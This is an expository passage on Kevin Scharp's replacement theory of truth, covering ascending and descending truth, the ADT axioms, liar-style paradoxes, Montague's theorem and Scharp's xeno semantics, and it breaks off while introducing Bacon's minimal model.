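The lesson is harder to apply to truth. The error in using "mass" grows gradually with speed, and anyone who knows the speed can calculate it. Ascending and descending truth either agree about a sentence or they don't. "True" is safe to use when they agree, but speakers can't always tell whether they do. Scharp accepts that whether they agree can depend on seemingly irrelevant facts, such as which other sentences are printed on a page.

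### Did "mass" really split in two?

John Earman and Arthur Fine argued that Newton's concept of mass was consistent after all. They thought that mass is proper mass, and that physicists had falsely believed it equals momentum divided by velocity. Earman pointed out that when Newton's theory and relativity are both written in a certain four-dimensional form, Newton's mass and proper mass obey three fundamental principles of the same form, while relativistic mass does not.

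Scharp replies that if someone in 1850 had denied that mass is momentum divided by velocity, nobody would have thought they were talking about mass. The principle was as good an example as any of what people then would have called true by definition. He also finds Earman's discovery unsurprising. Once people replace one concept with two, they can formulate new principles that favour one of the two, and one may prove more useful. Scharp says this could happen with truth as well.

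The reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that the old concept was inconsistent. But Scharp agrees that physicists now consider proper mass by far the more fundamental quantity. The history of mass therefore supports splitting a concept in two more strongly than keeping both of the resulting concepts.

### Explaining the old concept with the new ones

Scharp describes conceptual change in four stages. At first, people use a concept without suspecting that it is inconsistent. Next, they discover the inconsistency but keep using the concept because they have nothing better. Then someone proposes new concepts and a new theory, which agrees with the old theory in familiar cases and shows where the old theory is reliable. Finally, the new theory becomes the fundamental one, though people may still use the old one where it works. Scharp complains that other philosophers who consider truth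 inconsistent stop at the second stage.

Some of them, such as Eklund, also use truth to explain what sentences and words mean, including the word "true". If one of the principles of truth is false, a theory that relies on all of them will go wrong, and anyone whose theory relies on only some has to explain why the rest don't matter. Physicists never faced this problem with mass, because nobody uses mass to explain what the word "mass" means.

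Scharp therefore divides his account into two theories. In the *prescriptive* theory, he introduces ascending and descending truth and recommends them. In the *descriptive* theory, he uses these new concepts to explain how the ordinary word "true" works.

Scharp argues that people can decide what should replace "true" before they fully understand how it works now, as long as they understand it well enough. He illustrates this with a story adapted from Hasok Chang's work on the history of temperature. Mindy is very short-sighted and wears a monocle, which has begun to distort what she sees. When she takes it off to inspect it, she can't see well enough to find anything wrong. So she puts it back on and looks in a mirror. The scratch on the lens spoils her view of the scratch, but she can tell that it is there and that she needs a new lens. Her optometrist has none in stock, so she buys glasses.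 Through these she can see the damage much better than she could in the mirror.

The monocle represents the concept of truth and the glasses represent its successors. The story is persuasive because a scratch leaves most of a lens clear, but a contradiction is more destructive, since in classical logic everything follows from it. Someone who uses the concept of truth to diagnose its own defect therefore has to avoid some of the inferences the concept seems to allow. Scharp gives containment this temporary role of limiting the damage until she has the new concepts.

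### Seven conditions for a theory of truth

In the 2010 draft, Scharp lists seven conditions that an acceptable theory of truth has to meet. They apply to the whole theory, including its account of the ordinary word "true":

1. T-In and T-Out are constitutive of truth. The theory does not have to imply that both are true.
2. The theory is compatible with classical logic.
3. It covers a general concept of truth, which applies to sentences of every language, and not just "true in English" or "true in French".
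4. "True" has a single meaning, which does not shift with the context.
5. The theory does not lead to revenge paradoxes, either by contradicting itself or by implying that parts of itself are not true.
6. The theory is *internalisable*. This means that any natural language can be extended so that people can state the theory in the extended language and also apply it to that language.
7. The theory has the virtues that people want in any theory. Scharp mentions consistency, simplicity, power, depth and *modesty*, by which he means that accepting the theory does not force people to give up unrelated views.

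To defend classical logic, Scharp imagines a conversation between Martin and Ralph. Martin gives the ancient proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It supposes that there are only finitely many and derives a contradiction. Ralph calls the proof invalid because of the liar paradox. Martin is baffled, since prime numbers have nothing to do with the liar. Scharp thinks people may have good reasons to change their logic, but those reasons should come from the study of good reasoning rather than from a puzzle about one concept.

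In the story, Ralph objects that the proof lacks the premise that either there are infinitely many primes or there are not. But he could grant this premise, because he has no reason to doubt excluded middle in arithmetic. Scharp acknowledged to Grossi that logicians who give up excluded middle can get classical reasoning back by assuming excluded middle where they need it, and that this works pretty well. A weaker logic then requires an extra assumption in each area of mathematics, which is a nuisance, but the theorems still hold.

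The requirement that a theory of truth apply to the language it is stated in comes from the work of Scharp's supervisor, Brandom, who wanted a theory of meaning to be able to give the meanings of its own sentences. The logical positivists had failed a similar test, because they held that the meaning of a term is the method of verifying it, and nobody could verify that claim. Scharp told Grossi that he saw the same kind of problem when he began to work on truth, because many theories of truth do not apply to the language they are stated in.

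With the condition that "true" does not shift its meaning, Scharp rejects attempts to dissolve the liar paradox by claiming that the word changes its meaning halfway through the argument. In his own theory, though, "true" is assessment-sensitive, so whether it applies to a sentence can depend on who is judging. A reader who took "invariant" at face value would therefore wrongly conclude that his theory fails his own test.

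Greenough's summary suggests that the published book kept the main requirements. According to the summary, T-In and T-Out are central constitutive principles of truth, and the new language retains classical logic, can be used to describe its own sentences, and doesn't give rise to a strengthened form of the liar.

Scharp claims that only a theory on which truth is inconsistent can meet all seven conditions. But the first two conditions nearly guarantee this, given the direct argument from liar sentences, and a philosopher who prefers a weaker logic will reject at least one of them. The conditions are therefore more useful as a specification for Scharp's own theory than as a neutral way to choose between his theory and its rivals.

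### Why one successor is not enough

Many solutions to the liar paradox could count as replacements for truth, since they give up something that seemed essential to the concept. Most of them offer a single successor. Suppose someone proposes a successor called "X". To do everything truth was supposed to do, X must obey its own versions of T-In and T-Out. But then the sentence "this sentence is not X" leads to a contradiction just as the liar sentence L does, because that derivation uses nothing about truth except the two principles. So in classical logic, no consistent concept can obey both principles for every sentence of a language that contains such a sentence.

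A single successor could obey both principles in a weaker logic, but Scharp thinks that this leads to revenge paradoxes. It could instead obey just one of them, but Ann uses both. As with the modularity theorem, she needs T-Out to endorse Bob's statement by calling it true. She needs T-In to reject it by calling it not true, because T-In guarantees that the statement would be true if things were as he said. If the successor obeys only T-Out, she can endorse the statement by saying that it has the new status, but she can't reject it by saying that it lacks that status. If the successor obeys only T-In, she can reject the statement by saying that it lacks the status, but she can't endorse it by saying that it has the status.

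Scharp proposes a separate concept for each principle. Ascending truth obeys T-In and takes its name from Quine's phrase "semantic ascent", the step from talking about snow to talking about the sentence "snow is white". Descending truth obeys T-Out, which allows the reverse step. Scharp notes that the liar paradox, Curry's paradox and Stephen Yablo's paradox all rely on both principles. In Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an infinite series says that all the later ones are untrue. These arguments all fail if no single concept obeys both principles. But Montague's theorem still raises a problem for T-Out, even without T-In.

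It is debatable whether Scharp needs two concepts. He stipulates that a sentence is ascending true if and only if its negation is not descending true. Anyone who has descending truth and the word "not" can therefore define ascending truth, just as "possible" can be defined as "not necessarily not". A separate word for ascending truth is convenient, but it isn't needed to express anything. For example, Ann could reject Bob's statement by saying that its negation is descending true.

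The philosopher Vann McGee had already proposed a pair of replacements in 1991, and Scharp knew of nobody else who had. McGee's pair consists of a vague concept of truth and a concept of *definite* truth. According to Scharp, the vague concept violates both T-In and T-Out, whereas each of Scharp's successor concepts always obeys one of these principles. Scharp contrasts his approach with asking too much of one concept and then introducing another to "clean up after the resulting mess". He also objects that McGee's theory is subject to revenge paradoxes. But he told Grossi that McGee was one of the few others who, like him, insisted that a theory of truth should apply to its own language.

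### What the successors must be like

Ascending and descending truth should resemble truth as closely as they can without producing paradoxes. In the draft, Scharp lists about thirty principles about truth that people commonly accept. One is that if two sentences are true, the sentence that joins them with "and" is also true. He requires every principle to survive, either as a principle about one of the two new concepts or in a mixed form that involves both.

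The principle about "and" has this mixed form: if "p" and "q" are both descending true, then "p and q" is ascending true. This holds because T-Out gives us p and q, and "p and q" is then ascending true by T-In. A similar argument shows that if p implies q and "p" is descending true, then "q" is ascending true.

Scharp did not go through the whole list, for lack of space, but these examples suggest a general recipe. In simple cases, we write "descending true" where the original principle assumes that something is true, and "ascending true" where it concludes that something is true. T-Out then takes us from the assumptions to ordinary claims, and T-In takes us from ordinary claims to the conclusion. The requirement is not very demanding, because the recipe is so easy to apply. A mixed principle is also weaker than the original, since its assumption is stronger and its conclusion weaker. We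 can't use its conclusion to start another such argument, because ascending truth does not imply descending truth.

This loss should not matter for most sentences, because Scharp also requires the two successors to agree about them. He calls a sentence *safe* if it is either descending true or not ascending true, and *unsafe* if it is ascending true but not descending true. "Snow is white" should be safe because it is both ascending and descending true, and "Snow is green" because it is neither. Every sentence without semantic words, such as "true", "refers" or "ascending true", has to be safe. For safe sentences, Scharp wants the successors to obey all the principles that people expect truth to obey.

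This requirement guides people who apply Scharp's formal theory to an actual language, but it is not one of the theory's axioms. They need the guidance because, as Asay points out, the axioms alone do not settle whether "snow is white" is descending true. The requirement covers more sentences in the published book than in the draft. Scharp says in his replies that he stipulated in the book that all grounded sentences are safe, including those that contain a semantic word, such as "'snow is white' is true".

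The new semantics can replace the old one because the two successor concepts usually agree. Scharp told Grossi that a sentence's ascending and descending truth conditions are the same in almost all cases, and that they are then just its truth conditions. They differ only for sentences like the liar. A linguist who adopted the new theory could therefore keep her explanations of ordinary sentences, much as engineers kept Newton's mechanics for cars and bridges.

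Finally, Scharp wants the class of unsafe sentences to be as small as possible. It has to include liar sentences but should exclude harmless ones. This aim doesn't settle how to classify every sentence. For example, if a sentence says of itself that it is descending true, T-In and T-Out allow us to classify it as descending true or as not even ascending true. The sentence is safe either way, so the aim gives us no reason to prefer one classification to the other.

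## How do ascending truth and descending truth work?

Scharp sets out the rules for ascending and descending truth in a formal theory called ADT, which consists of twenty axioms used together with classical logic. In his 2018 replies, he described ADT as a "proto-theory" that any adequate theory of the two concepts should contain. He does not claim that the axioms cover everything worth saying about them.

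In the formulas below, D("p") means that "p" is descending true, A("p") means that "p" is ascending true, and S("p") means that "p" is safe. The arrow → means "if ..., then", and ↔ means "if and only if". In classical logic, an "if" sentence fails only when its first part holds and its second part does not. The letters p and q can be any sentences, including ones that contain "ascending true" or "descending true".

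### The twenty axioms

Seven axioms in the 2010 draft are about descending truth:

- **D1.** D("p") → p. If a sentence is descending true, then what it says is the case. This is T-Out.
- **D2.** D("not p") → not D("p"). A sentence and its negation are never both descending true.
- **D3.** D("p and q") → (D("p") and D("q")). If an "and" sentence is descending true, so are both of its parts.
- **D4.** (D("p") or D("q")) → D("p or q"). If either part of an "or" sentence is descending true, so is the whole sentence.
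- **D5.** Every truth of classical logic is descending true.
- **D6.** Every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is descending true.
- **D7.** Every instance of the other nineteen axioms is descending true.

D1 specifies what follows when a sentence is descending true, and D5 to D7 specify that certain sentences are. Scharp includes arithmetic because logicians use it to construct self-referential sentences, and he does not want to restrict self-reference. He includes D7 because he wants the principles of his theory to have a better status than a liar sentence.

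The next six axioms are about ascending truth:

- **A1.** p → A("p"). If something is the case, then the sentence that says so is ascending true. This is T-In.
- **A2.** not A("p") → A("not p"). At least one of a sentence and its negation is ascending true.
- **A3.** (A("p") or A("q")) → A("p or q"). If either part of an "or" sentence is ascending true, so is the whole sentence.
- **A4.** A("p and q") → (A("p") and A("q")). If an "and" sentence is ascending true, so are both of its parts.
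- **A5.** No sentence that contradicts classical logic is ascending true.
- **A6.** The negation of an axiom of Peano arithmetic is never ascending true.

The remaining seven link the two concepts, define safety, and deal with names:

- **M1.** D("p") ↔ not A("not p"). A sentence is descending true if and only if its negation is not ascending true.
- **M2.** S("p") ↔ (D("p") or not A("p")). A sentence is safe if and only if it is descending true or not ascending true.
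- **M3.** (p and S("p")) → D("p"). Descending truth obeys T-In for safe sentences.
- **M4.** (A("p") and S("p")) → p. Ascending truth obeys T-Out for safe sentences.
- **E1, E2 and E3.** If two names stand for the same thing, swapping them in a sentence does not change whether it is descending true (E1), ascending true (E2) or safe (E3). For example, "Mark Twain was a writer" and "Samuel Clemens was a writer" have the same status.

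The published book seems to have kept the draft's list. Asay counts twenty principles in the book, of which ten involve ascending truth and eleven involve descending truth. The draft's list gives the same numbers, with ascending truth appearing in A1 to A6, M1, M2, M4 and E2, and descending truth in D1 to D7, M1, M2, M3 and E1.

Some of the axioms are redundant. D2 follows from D1, because if "p" and "not p" were both descending true, D1 would give us both p and not p. A2 follows similarly from A1. In *Not Wanted*, Pinder (2019) takes D1, A1 and the definition of safety as the guiding idea of the theory and notes that M3 and M4 are simple consequences of them.

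M1 makes the two concepts *duals*, like obligation and permission. An act is obligatory if and only if we are not permitted to omit it. The matching principle for ascending truth, A("p") ↔ not D("not p"), isn't on the list. It follows from M1 as long as "not not p" always has the same status as "p", which it does in Scharp's model of the theory.

### Three possible statuses

Together, D1 and A1 put the two concepts and the sentence itself in order of strength:

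D("p") → p → A("p")

If a sentence is descending true, then what it says is the case, so it is also ascending true. A sentence can therefore be both, only ascending true, or neither.

| Status | Ascending true? | Descending true? | Example | Status of its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending true | Yes | Yes | "Snow is white or snow is not white" | Not ascending true |
| Unsafe | Yes | No | "This sentence is not descending true" | Unsafe |
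| Not ascending true | No | No | "Snow is white and snow is not white" | Descending true |

Sentences in the first and last rows are safe. The axioms settle all three examples, the first by D5 and the last by A5. To put "snow is white" in the first row and "snow is green" in the last, we also need Scharp's requirement that ordinary sentences are safe.

In his replies, Scharp ranks the three statuses. Descending truth is the best, and people ideally aim for it when they believe or assert something, though they cannot always attain it. Unsafe sentences come next, and sentences that are not ascending true are the worst.

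ADT's logic is classical, so for every sentence "p", either p or not p. The middle status, unsafe, is therefore different from "neither true nor false". If "p" is descending true, then p, and if "p" is not ascending true, then not p. If "p" is unsafe, either may be the case, and one of the two new liars is an example of each.

Statements about these statuses can themselves be ascending or descending true. By D1, if "'p' is descending true" is descending true, then "p" is descending true. The reverse is not a theorem of ADT, so adding another "is descending true" can make a claim stronger. A claim can become weaker with each added "is ascending true".

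### The two new liars

The ordinary liar sentence contains the word "true", which does not appear in ADT. But we can build a liar sentence from each of the new concepts. Let *d* be the sentence "*d* is not descending true".

1. Suppose that *d* is descending true.
2. Then "*d* is not descending true" is descending true. (*Substitution*, from 1.)
3. So *d* is not descending true. (*D1*, from 2.)
4. This contradicts the supposition, so *d* is not descending true. (From 1 and 3.)
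5. So "*d* is not descending true" is ascending true. (*A1*, from 4.)
6. So *d* is ascending true. (*Substitution*, from 5.)
7. So *d* is unsafe. (*M2*, from 4 and 6.)

In the old paradox, the next step after line 4 would be to use T-In to conclude that "*d* is not descending true" is descending true, and hence that *d* is descending true. This step fails because descending truth does not obey T-In. A1 allows only the weaker conclusion on line 5. M3 would allow the step if *d* were safe, but it is not.

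Line 4 is *d* itself, so ADT proves *d* and also proves that *d* is not descending true. These results are consistent because *d* is just the claim that *d* is not descending true. But they mean that some theorems of ADT are not descending true.

Now let *a* be the sentence "*a* is not ascending true".

1. Suppose that *a* is not ascending true.
2. Then "*a* is not ascending true" is ascending true. (*A1*, from 1.)
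3. So *a* is ascending true. (*Substitution*, from 2.)
4. This contradicts the supposition, so *a* is ascending true. (From 1 and 3.)
5. Suppose that *a* is descending true.
6. Then *a* is not ascending true. (*Substitution* and *D1*, from 5.)
7. This contradicts line 4, so *a* is not descending true. (From 4, 5 and 6.)
8. So *a* is unsafe. (*M2*, from 4 and 7.)

The next step in the old paradox would be to apply T-Out to line 4. We would infer that *a* is not ascending true from the premise that "*a* is not ascending true" is ascending true. This step fails because ascending truth does not obey T-Out.

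Line 4 contradicts *a*, so ADT refutes *a*, but it proves *d*. Both sentences are unsafe, so if we know only that a sentence is unsafe, we can't tell whether to accept it.

The negation of *d* is also unsafe. It is ascending true by M1, because *d* is not descending true. It is not descending true, because if it were, D1 would let us infer that *d* is descending true, which line 4 of the first argument rules out. Pinder gives a similar proof that the sentence "*d* is descending true" is not descending true.

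This explains why some axioms work in only one direction. By D5, "*d* or not *d*" is descending true, though neither of its parts is, so D4 has no converse. By A5, "*d* and not *d*" is not ascending true, though both of its parts are, so A4 has no converse either. In the text leading up to his list, Scharp mistakenly says that joining two ascending true sentences with "and" always produces an ascending true sentence. Pinder's summary of ADT includes the same rule. Adding it to the axioms would lead to a contradiction, because it would make "*d* and not *d*" ascending true.

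Some sentences are unsafe only because of where they appear. In section 13.9.2 of the draft, Scharp writes a sentence that denies descending truth to every sentence in that section that begins with an "E". It is the only such sentence, so it is unsafe for the same reason as *d*. He adds that in another section it would not even have been ascending true, but this seems to be a slip. Section 13.9.2 would then have had no sentences beginning with "E", and in classical logic a claim about every member of an empty group holds. By A1, the sentence would have been ascending true. It would also have been grounded, and therefore safe and descending true under the rule in the published book.

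### Curry's and Yablo's paradoxes

Let *c* be the sentence "if *c* is descending true, then 0 = 1". Curry's paradox about *c* fails at the same step as the paradox about *d*.

1. Suppose that *c* is descending true.
2. Then if *c* is descending true, 0 = 1. (*Substitution* and *D1*, from 1.)
3. So 0 = 1. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Therefore, if *c* is descending true, then 0 = 1. (*Conditional proof*, from 1 to 3.)

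Line 4 is *c*, so ADT proves *c*. The old argument would now use T-In to conclude that *c* is descending true, and then that 0 = 1. Without T-In, we can instead conclude from line 4 that *c* is not descending true, since 0 is not 1. By A1, *c* is ascending true, so it is unsafe.

The version with ascending truth is "if this sentence is ascending true, then 0 = 1". Suppose it is not ascending true. Then its "if" part is false, so the whole sentence holds automatically, and by A1 it is ascending true. This contradicts the supposition, so the sentence is ascending true. In the old argument, we would then use T-Out to infer the sentence itself, and from that 0 = 1, but T-Out does not hold for ascending truth. The sentence is false, because its "if" part holds and its "then" part does not. By D1, it is not descending true, so it is unsafe as well.

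Scharp says without qualification that Curry sentences are unsafe, but these proofs depend on the fact that 0 is not 1. "If this sentence is descending true, then 1 + 1 = 2" is a theorem of arithmetic, so by D6 it is descending true and therefore safe. If we replace "1 + 1 = 2" with "snow is white", the sentence is still ascending true, but no axiom settles whether it is descending true.

In the new version of Yablo's infinite series, each sentence says that none of the later ones is descending true. Suppose that the first sentence is descending true. By D1, none of the others is descending true. So none of the sentences after the second is descending true, which is what the second sentence says. If descending truth obeyed T-In, the second sentence would be descending true, which contradicts the first. But A1 implies only that the second sentence is ascending true, so there is no contradiction.

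### "This sentence is descending true"

Let *t* be the sentence "*t* is descending true". Philosophers call a sentence that says it is true a *truth-teller*, and *t* is the version for descending truth. It creates no paradox, but ADT does not determine whether it is descending true. Applying D1 to *t* tells us only that if *t* is descending true, then *t* is descending true.

If *t* is descending true, it is safe. If it isn't, then what it says is not the case, but it may still be ascending true. Asay cites Andrew Bacon's observation that ADT allows for there being no descending true sentences besides those covered by D5 to D7. In that case neither *t* nor its negation would be descending true, and *t* would be unsafe. Scharp's aim of having as few unsafe sentences as possible rules this out, but leaves open whether *t* is descending true or not ascending true.

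In his replies, Scharp says that his views about truth-tellers depend on the *intended model* of ADT. This is a mathematical structure that satisfies all the axioms and also gives a status to sentences that the axioms leave open. He builds it in stages:

1. At the start, no sentence counts as descending true.
2. He works out which sentences hold on that assumption and uses the results to decide which of them count as descending true at the next stage.
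3. He repeats this until the set of descending true sentences stops changing.

*t* is false at the start because nothing is descending true yet. It therefore does not become descending true at the next stage, so it stays false there and, for the same reason, at every later stage. Its negation is true at every stage and becomes descending true. By duality, *t* is not ascending true, so it is safe and has the worst status.

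By duality, "This sentence is ascending true" means that its own negation is not descending true. This holds at the start, when nothing is descending true, and it continues to hold, so the sentence becomes descending true, which is the best status.

These results depend on how the construction begins. If *t* had counted as descending true at the start, it would have held at every stage and remained descending true. In the draft, Scharp gives no independent argument that truth-tellers should have the statuses that the model gives them. He treats the model's main components as technical devices for proving things about ADT, and takes no stand on what they mean intuitively.

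### Mixed principles

Some familiar principles about truth survive only in a mixed form. One is that if the truth of "p" guarantees the truth of "q", then q if p:

(T("p") → T("q")) → (p → q)

Here T("p") means that "p" is true. If we replace "true" with "ascending true", the principle fails. Let "p" be "0 = 0" and let "q" be *a*. Both sentences are ascending true, so if "p" is ascending true, then so is "q". But 0 = 0, and what *a* says is not the case.

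The principle also fails if "descending true" is used throughout. Let "p" be *d* and let "q" be "0 = 1". Since *d* is not descending true, it holds automatically that if "p" is descending true, then "q" is descending true. But what *d* says is the case, and 0 is not 1.

The mixed version is a theorem of ADT:

(A("p") → D("q")) → (p → q)

1. Suppose that if "p" is ascending true, then "q" is descending true.
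2. Suppose that p.
3. Then "p" is ascending true. (*A1*, from 2.)
4. So "q" is descending true. (From 1 and 3.)
5. So q. (*D1*, from 4.)
6. Therefore, if p, then q. (*Conditional proof*, from 2 to 5.)

Ascending truth comes first here because we have to get from p to the "if" part of the assumption, which A1 allows. We then have to get from the "then" part to q, which D1 allows.

The order is reversed in (p → q) → (D("p") → A("q")), where we can't strengthen A("q") to D("q"). ADT proves *d*, so it also proves that if 0 = 0, then *d*. But "0 = 0" is descending true and *d* is not. Scharp accepts such failures because Montague's theorem forces him to give up some attractive principle about descending truth.

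Another mixed principle takes the place of the missing converse of D4: D("p or q") → (A("p") or A("q")). If "p or q" is descending true, then by D1 either p or q, so by A1 at least one of the two sentences is ascending true. For "*d* or not *d*", both "*d*" and "not *d*" are ascending true.

The draft's axioms cover "not", "and" and "or" but have no special rules for "every" and "some". Scharp was confident that he could add such rules, for instance that if a general claim is descending true, so are all of its instances.

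### What happens when a sentence is safe

Suppose that "p" is safe. By D1 and A1, if "p" is descending true, then p, and if p, then "p" is ascending true. By the definition of safety, "p" is either descending true or not ascending true. So if it is ascending true, it must also be descending true. D("p"), p and A("p") are therefore equivalent:

D("p") ↔ p ↔ A("p")

Conversely, if these three are equivalent for some sentence, that sentence is safe, because either p, in which case "p" is descending true, or not p, in which case "p" is not ascending true. Safe sentences are exactly those for which both concepts obey both T-In and T-Out. In a claim about a safe sentence, we can replace "true" with either successor without changing whether the claim holds.

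The axioms alone do not quite guarantee that the two concepts obey all the usual principles about truth for safe sentences, because no axiom makes "p and q" safe whenever "p" and "q" are both safe. If "p" and "q" are both descending true, "p and q" is ascending true, but ADT has no general rule that makes it descending true.

This gap does not matter for grounded sentences. If "p" and "q" are grounded, so is "p and q", and Scharp stipulates that grounded sentences are safe. Bacon also showed that Scharp could consistently add the missing rule that if "p" and "q" are descending true, so is "p and q". Scharp replied that he first wanted to know which other principles adding it would rule out, since some of them might make the two concepts more useful for explaining what sentences mean.

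## What must the theory give up to stay consistent?

Bacon's extra rule about "and" is harmless, but a similar rule about "if" would make ADT inconsistent. Under this rule, if "p" and "if p, then q" are both descending true, then so is "q". Logicians call the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q" *modus ponens*, so the rule would make descending truth *closed* under modus ponens. By Montague's theorem, descending truth can't be closed in this way and also have the other features Scharp wants for it.

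### Montague's theorem

Philosophers have mostly discussed the theorem in connection with necessity, but it applies to any predicate of sentences. For descending truth, it shows that no consistent theory can include all four of these principles:

- **T-Out:** If "p" is descending true, then p.
- **T-Out is descending true:** Every instance of T-Out is itself descending true.
- **Logic:** Every truth of logic is descending true.
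- **Closure:** Descending truth is closed under modus ponens.

The theorem also assumes a little arithmetic, which guarantees that the language can refer to its own sentences.

A short proof uses the descending liar *d*, the sentence "*d* is not descending true". Let *m* be the instance of T-Out for *d*, the sentence "if *d* is descending true, then *d* is not descending true".

1. *m* is descending true. (*T-Out is descending true*.)
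2. "If *m*, then *d* is not descending true" is descending true, because it has the form "if (if p, then not p), then not p", which is a truth of logic. (*Logic*.)
3. So "*d* is not descending true" is descending true. (*Closure*, from 1 and 2.)
4. So *d* is descending true. (*Substitution*, from 3.)
5. But *d* is not descending true. (This follows from *T-Out* alone, as before.)

ADT includes the first three principles as D1, D7 and D5, so it must give up closure. Dropping excluded middle would not help, because the proof never uses it.

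The proof works because *m* and *d* are logically equivalent. "If p, then not p" fails only when p holds, so it is equivalent to "not p". *m* therefore holds exactly when *d* is not descending true, which is exactly when *d* holds. Scharp makes the same point about ordinary truth in his replies. The instance of T-Out for the liar sentence L is "if L is true, then L is not true", which is equivalent to L. Someone who accepts T-Out and thinks that equivalent sentences must have the same status therefore has to treat this instance, which is part of her own theory, as she treats the liar. Either she calls both true, which hardly anyone wants to do, or her theory implies that part of itself is not true.

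### Choosing what to give up

Scharp has to keep T-Out, because it defines descending truth. If he gave up the principle that T-Out is descending true, his theory would be self-refuting, since its own central axiom would lack the best status. He also sees no reason to think that truths of logic lack this status. He therefore gives up closure, and he finds it odd that so few others have done the same. Most formal theories of truth, read as theories of descending truth, instead imply that some instances of T-Out are not descending true.

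Scharp also argues, relying on Field's *Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency* (2006), that closure could not be kept anyway. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Field examined a tempting argument that would give such a proof if mathematicians could carry it out inside the theory. In this argument, the axioms are true and the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so all the theorems are true. Contradictions are not true, so the theory never proves one. Since a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, some step of the argument must fail inside it.

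Scharp reports Field's conclusion that classical theories with T-In or T-Out imply that some of their own principles do not preserve truth. Field reached similar conclusions about non-classical theories, though Bacon disputes some of these cases. *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth*, in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, describes a class of theories that Field left out. These theories cannot prove that all their axioms are true, but they do not imply that any axiom is false or that any rule fails to preserve truth.

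Scharp overstates his case when he concludes that even if he had given up one of the other principles, "we would be stuck with this one anyway". In the draft, he counts an axiom as a rule of inference without premises, so an untrue axiom counts as a failure to preserve truth. The only such failure he reports for classical theories with T-Out is that the instance of T-Out for the liar is not true. A theorist who accepts that result can still keep closure. In Kripke's construction, for example, "if p, then q" is true only if "p" is false or "q" is true, so if "p" is also true, "q" must be true. The case for giving up closure therefore depends on how bad it is for a theory to be self-refuting.

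### What changes without closure

People can reason as they did before. By the mixed principles, a valid argument from descending true premises still has an ascending true conclusion. If the conclusion is safe, it is also descending true, so the loss affects only arguments with unsafe conclusions.

For each particular valid argument, ADT proves that if the premises are descending true, the conclusion is ascending true. But it can't prove the general claim that this holds for every valid argument. Scharp attributes this limit to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The general claim would imply that all theorems of ADT are ascending true. Since contradictions are never ascending true, ADT would then prove its own consistency.

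Ascending true premises guarantee much less about a conclusion than descending true premises do. Both *d* and its negation are ascending true, but the contradiction they imply is not. Even a single premise can be enough. "Not *d*" is ascending true, and it implies "not *m*" because *d* and *m* are equivalent. But *m* is descending true, so by M1 "not *m*" is not ascending true. A valid argument can therefore lead from a sentence that is ascending true but not descending true to one that is neither.

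The failure of closure also explains how ADT can have descending true axioms but a theorem, *d*, that is not descending true. The proof of *d* can start from *m* and a truth of logic, both descending true, but its last step does not preserve descending truth.

Logicians usually treat equivalent sentences as interchangeable, and Scharp admits that they may find it counterintuitive that ADT does not. ADT implies that *d* is not descending true and that *m* is, even though the two are equivalent. It doesn't determine whether "*d* or *d*", which is equivalent to both, is descending true.

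### Why ordinary models fail

A contradiction could easily go unnoticed among twenty axioms, so Scharp needed to prove that they are consistent. The usual method is to construct a *model*, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. A theory with a model is consistent because classical logic never derives a contradiction from sentences that hold in a structure. Scharp builds his model with set theory, so he proves only that ADT is consistent if set theory is.

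Descending and ascending truth are related as necessity and possibility are, so Scharp starts with the models logicians use for those. Such a model contains a set of possible worlds, some of which are *accessible* from others. "Necessarily p" holds at a world if p holds at every world accessible from it. If p and "if p, then q" hold at all those worlds, then so does q. Necessity is therefore closed under modus ponens in every such model, but Montague's theorem shows that descending truth cannot be.

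*Neighbourhood* models avoid this problem. Each world has a list of sets of worlds, and "necessarily p" holds at a world if the set of worlds where p holds is on its list. Suppose there are four worlds, and the list for world 1 contains only {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Let p hold at worlds 1 and 2, and let q hold at worlds 1 and 3. "If p, then q" fails only at world 2, so it holds at worlds 1, 3 and 4. Both p and "if p, then q" are therefore necessary at world 1, but q is not necessary there because {1, 3} is not on the list.

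The logician Dana Scott noticed that these models still don't work for ADT because they can't distinguish sentences that hold at the same worlds. Both *d* and "0 = 0" are theorems of ADT, so in a model of ADT both would hold at every world. If "0 = 0" were descending true, *d* would be too.

### Xeno semantics

Scharp solved this problem with a new kind of model he named *xeno semantics*, after his dog. In a xeno model, the status of a sentence depends on its grammatical form as well as on the worlds where it holds, because the worlds accessible from a given world can vary with the form. "Necessarily p" holds at a world if every world accessible from it for sentences of p's form has the set of worlds where p holds on its list.

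In a model with two worlds, one of two equivalent sentences can be necessary while the other is not. Let the list for world 1 contain only {1, 2}, and the list for world 2 only {2}. Suppose S and T have different forms but both hold at both worlds. From world 1, only world 1 is accessible for sentences like S, but world 2 is also accessible for sentences like T. At world 1, S is necessary because {1, 2} is on the list for world 1, but T is not, because {1, 2} is missing from the list for world 2.

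Descending truth is also harder to model than necessity. "Necessarily" attaches to a sentence, so we can evaluate "necessarily p" by evaluating the shorter sentence p first. But "is descending true" attaches to a *name* of a sentence, and the name in *d* stands for *d* itself. Since there is no shorter sentence to evaluate first, Scharp has to build his model in stages.

He does this twice. The first time, he uses neighbourhood models, and *d* never settles. It holds at the start, since nothing is descending true yet. It therefore counts as descending true at the next stage, where it no longer holds, and so it loses that status at the stage after. Scharp uses this first sequence to identify which sentences settle and which keep changing. He then gives the changing ones accessibility relations that prevent them from ever being descending true. When he runs the process again with these relations,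 it reaches a *fixed point*, a stage that leads only to itself. The sentences that count as descending true at this stage are exactly those that should by the definition, and all the axioms of ADT hold.

But *m* is equivalent to *d*, so it keeps changing in the first sequence too. If Scharp treated *m* like *d*, *m* would not be descending true, and D7 would fail. He therefore makes an exception for instances of T-Out. A consistency proof permits this, because it requires only *some* structure in which the axioms hold. But the model can't be used to explain why *m* should have a better status than *d*, because he built the difference into it.

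### Bacon's minimal model

Bacon found a much simpler model that is *minimal*, meaning that as few sentences as possible are descending true. We can think of it as a list of the sentences that the axioms require to be descending true: truths of logic, theorems of arithmetic, instances of the other axioms, and a few more that rules such as D4 add. A sentence is descending true if it is on the list, and ascending true if its negation is not on the list.

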